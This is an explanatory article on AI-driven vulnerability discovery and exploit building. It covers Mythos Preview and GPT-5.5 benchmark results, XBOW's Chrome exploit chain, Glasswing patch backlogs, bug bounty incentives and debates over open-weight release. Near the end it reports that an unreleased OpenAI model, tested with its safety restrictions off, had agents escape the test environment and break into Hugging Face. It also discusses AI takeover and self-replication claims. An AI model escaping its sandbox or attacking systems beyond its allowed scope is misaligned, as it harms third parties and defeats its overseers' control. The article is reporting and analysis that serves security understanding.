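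Epoch AI separates the two skills that Dolan-Gavitt mentioned in 2025. For building exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored two or three months ahead. One of the benchmarks behind the jump gives models known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome where XBOW's chain began, and scores how much control they gain. The index isn't wholly independent of Dolan-Gavitt's employer, XBOW, because it includes the company's own web hacking benchmark. Epoch AI couldn't confirm how that benchmark works.

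Epoch AI's answer is much less clear for finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some of them Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security start-up AISLE says even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

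If that is right, the skill that improved most clearly in 2026 was one that CyberGym did not test. Attackers need that skill to turn a list of bugs into an attack, so Dolan-Gavitt's forecast looks better supported now than it was by the evidence available in 2025.

Benchmarks for finding and fixing bugs no longer separate the leading models well. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a leaderboard dated 5 November, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%, four points behind the leader, Meta's Muse Wonder. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at about 5 cents per test, a sixtieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost. Fixing a bug is a different job from joining three of them into an attack, so these scores don't show that MiMo could also have built the Chrome chain.

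Anthropic has since reported results more like XBOW's. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), the company said in October 2026 that an unreleased model had built five working exploit chains in lab tests, against targets that included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. The flaws it reported have since been fixed. Anthropic was describing its own model, without the outside test that Google's reward programme gave XBOW, but its results make the Chrome chain seem less likely to be an isolated case. Anthropic's model was still private, while XBOW had used one already on sale to the public.

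## Whether attackers or defenders gain, and who should have the models

Dolan-Gavitt thinks AI will make systems harder to protect in the near term, because attackers will get advanced tools before defenders can fix everything. He discussed this with the interviewer Gabe Fleisher in a 2026 conversation about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. XBOW's *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever* summarises the conversation in the company's words and ends by describing its product. It also calls him a co-founder of XBOW, which his Smashing Security biographies don't. The summary is decent evidence of his argument but weak evidence of how confidently he made it.

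Dolan-Gavitt argues that models can now find vulnerabilities, connect obscure technical details, and write and test exploits without stopping, so work that once took specialists weeks can take hours. Flaws that look too limited or too complex to pursue may also become usable when an agent can spend days on them. Keeping the strongest models from the public may help defenders for a while, but he expects comparable tools to spread quickly. Organisations won't fix every vulnerable system before that happens, though they can use the same technology to test their software continuously and fix flaws earlier.

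XBOW's Chrome exploit chain supports the point about cost, though there are doubts about its figures of six days and $40,000. The rest of the argument depends on how quickly the tools spread and how quickly people fix vulnerabilities, and evidence on both emerged in 2026.

### The comparison with the Morris worm

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers through flaws in common Unix software. It disrupted thousands of machines when the internet was still small. The interview begins with this worm because it showed that harmful software could spread between connected computers far faster than organisations could respond.

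At first, researchers discussed software flaws on closed mailing lists, and makers were often hostile to people who reported them. The two sides eventually settled on responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix (90 days is common) and only then publishes the details. Bug bounty programs later began paying people for their reports.

According to XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt argues that AI is now upsetting this balance. XBOW doesn't explain how in its summary, but the waiting period is an obvious weakness. Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days protects users only if nobody else finds it in that time. That was fairly likely when finding flaws took rare skill, but it is less likely when many people can run a model over the same code.

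Releasing a fix also carries a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. In its launch post for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model writing working exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely patched.

The comparison with 1988 is imperfect. At that time there was hardly any organised way to respond to an attack across the internet, and the United States set up its first computer emergency response team because of the worm. Such institutions exist today, and the worry is whether they can handle the volume.

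### How much time restricted access bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because the model had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two produced by Anthropic's previous flagship. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software first. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, puts the number of organisations at roughly 50, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. He likens the arrangement to responsible disclosure, though he has reservations about it.

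On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's partners had a clear advantage over other organisations for at most 23 days.

This confirms what Dolan-Gavitt said about spread, but he may not have been predicting it. XBOW's summary of the interview is undated, so the interview could have taken place after GPT-5.5 came out.

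"Comparable" also hides a difference. A benchmark called ExploitGym gives models 898 real vulnerabilities, in software such as the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8 engine, and asks for a working exploit for each. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes its results:

| Model | Exploits built, out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
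| Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% |
| Each of the others tested | fewer than 15 | under 2% |

The public model had about three-quarters as many successes as the restricted one, and both were far ahead of nearly all other models. But customers may not all get the public model's full ability, because developers can block hacking requests or, as Saxe mentions in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, pass them to weaker models.

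GPT-5.5 came from a competitor, so nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have delayed it. A longer head start would have required several companies to hold back together, or governments to make them do so. Dolan-Gavitt's view that restriction helps only temporarily seems right for a restriction by one company. It applies less clearly to a coordinated restriction, which nobody had tried.

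### How much of it anyone fixed

At the launch, Anthropic said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no patch. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* gives the company's figures for open-source software six weeks later, covering more than 1,000 projects:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found, before full checking | 23,019 |
| Of these, rated or suspected to be high or critical severity | 6,202 |
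| Of the serious ones, confirmed | more than 1,500 |
| Of the serious ones, patched | almost 100 |

Under 2% of the suspected serious flaws and under 7% of the confirmed ones had a patch. By then, GPT-5.5 had been available for nearly three weeks. The head start was much too short for the work Glasswing had created.

Some of that work will turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic expected at most 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws (63%) to be confirmed as serious, with the rest proving less serious or not real. After six weeks, many disclosure deadlines also hadn't passed, and the number of patches will have grown since. But the figures count fixes that maintainers had written, and users still have to install them.

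LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* explains why patching flaws is so much slower than finding them. Someone has to confirm the flaw, understand what may be very old code, write a repair that doesn't create new problems and test it in different environments. Legal review and coordination between companies then take more time, and AI does little to speed up either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports that an industry veteran similarly thinks the real problem is fixing flaws, not finding them.

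A well-funded defender like Google can release many fixes quickly. Lilly (2026) reports in *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates* that the company moved Chrome to two updates a week in the summer and was developing a way to patch the browser without disturbing open tabs. In September, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed 230 security fixes in a single release. More frequent updates give attackers less time to study a fix and use it against people who don't have it yet.

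Dolan-Gavitt's claim that organisations can't fix everything in time is therefore well supported, but some systems are harder to update than others. Chrome largely updates itself, while a factory controller may run the same software for ten years, and its maker may no longer exist.

His more hopeful claim, that the same tools help defenders, is also well founded. A company can test its code before release, when outsiders can't yet attack it. It can also fix a flaw without building a complete exploit, which an attacker needs. These advantages most help organisations that can act on what they find, and those are also the ones that can afford XBOW. More testing may only add to the backlog at a volunteer project that already has a long queue of reports.

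### What the bounties reward

A bug bounty affects who hears about a flaw first. The finder can report it, sell it to someone else or keep it for later, and the payment is one reason to report it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found a significant increase in high-value reports after Google raised its rewards, by up to 200% for the most important flaws.

Google reduced its rewards for Chrome bugs in May 2026, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). On 13 October, the day Dolan-Gavitt published his account of the Chrome chain, it raised the base payment for memory corruption flaws fourfold, to $2,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the increase as only a partial reversal.

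Under the new rates, a single flaw still earns far less than a finished attack. *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists up to $8,000 for a memory flaw in the renderer, a flat $5,000 for a V8 sandbox problem, and up to $20,000 for a memory flaw in one of Chrome's more privileged processes. If XBOW's three flaws fell into those categories, they would have earned at most $33,000 separately. That is less than XBOW spent on model usage and about an eighth of the $250,000 it received for the full chain.

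Someone who finds one of the bugs needed for an exploit chain therefore has a reason to keep it secret while looking for the others, which leaves users at risk. But someone else may find the same bug first. Google already knew about one that XBOW had planned to use. Such collisions should become more common as AI makes bugs easier to find, which would make hoarding them less valuable.

This argument is based on the prices and shouldn't be credited to Dolan-Gavitt. Dolan-Gavitt writes about how the exploit worked but not about the award, which a separate company announcement covers.

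One of the October changes addresses the shortage of fixes. Google now pays a flat $2,000 for medium-severity flaws that don't involve memory, but only if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one.

### What the sceptics dispute

The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) mostly address a different question from Dolan-Gavitt's, though they sound like his opponents. They object to predictions that AI systems will escape human control and take over the internet. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is no chance that Anthropic's best models will copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could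 take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin says Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would break in, survive or avoid the police.

Dolan-Gavitt's argument doesn't depend on any of this happening. A criminal who pays for a model can attack an unpatched server without the model escaping. He and the sceptics recommend fairly similar next steps, though they rely more on established security controls and he emphasises testing with AI, which his employer sells. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that talk of doom distracts businesses and open-source maintainers from strengthening their systems.

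The incident behind much of that talk is also evidence of what AI agents can do to a real target. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on an unreleased model with its safety restrictions switched off. The model's agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Hugging Face had active defenders, and it detected the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

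### FauxPilot and models that researchers control

Long before Mythos, Dolan-Gavitt was interested in who controls a model. In 2022 he released FauxPilot, a free alternative to GitHub Copilot that runs open-weight models on the user's own hardware.

Privacy is one reason to want downloadable models, since a hosted assistant sends a programmer's unpublished code to another company. Researchers also need to repeat their experiments. GitHub can change Copilot whenever it likes, so nobody can rerun the 2021 study on the 2021 version, but a downloaded model stays the same. A hosted model may also refuse security work, because a defender's request for an exploit can look identical to an attacker's.

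FauxPilot was a code-completion tool, not a hacking tool, so it doesn't show what he thinks about releasing the weights of a model like Mythos. XBOW's summary of the interview doesn't include his views on open-weight models or refusals.

The Hugging Face case shows why defenders might want such models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) says the company investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The evidence included live credentials and the names of internal machines, which a victim would rather not send to an outside provider. Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts efforts to secure software. Saxe argues more broadly that tighter release rules and stricter guardrails also hold back the start-ups and independent researchers who build defences.

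But attackers get the same models. They can remove an open model's safeguards, and no company sees what they ask it to do. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* describes the fear that someone will release an open-weight equivalent of Mythos before the world's software is ready. It replies that critics of open-weight models combine too many unknowns into one sweeping policy, and that this policy could itself leave defenders less prepared.

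The Glasswing figures make that fear reasonable, since only a small fraction of the serious flaws had fixes when a comparable model was already on sale. The need for hardware, which Tait points out, would slow some attackers, but a criminal group can rent or steal computing power. Some attackers may manage with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, and withholding the best models wouldn't stop them. It might still prevent worse harm, and releasing a model's weights is harder to undo than withholding them, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, while OpenAI can close an attacker's account.
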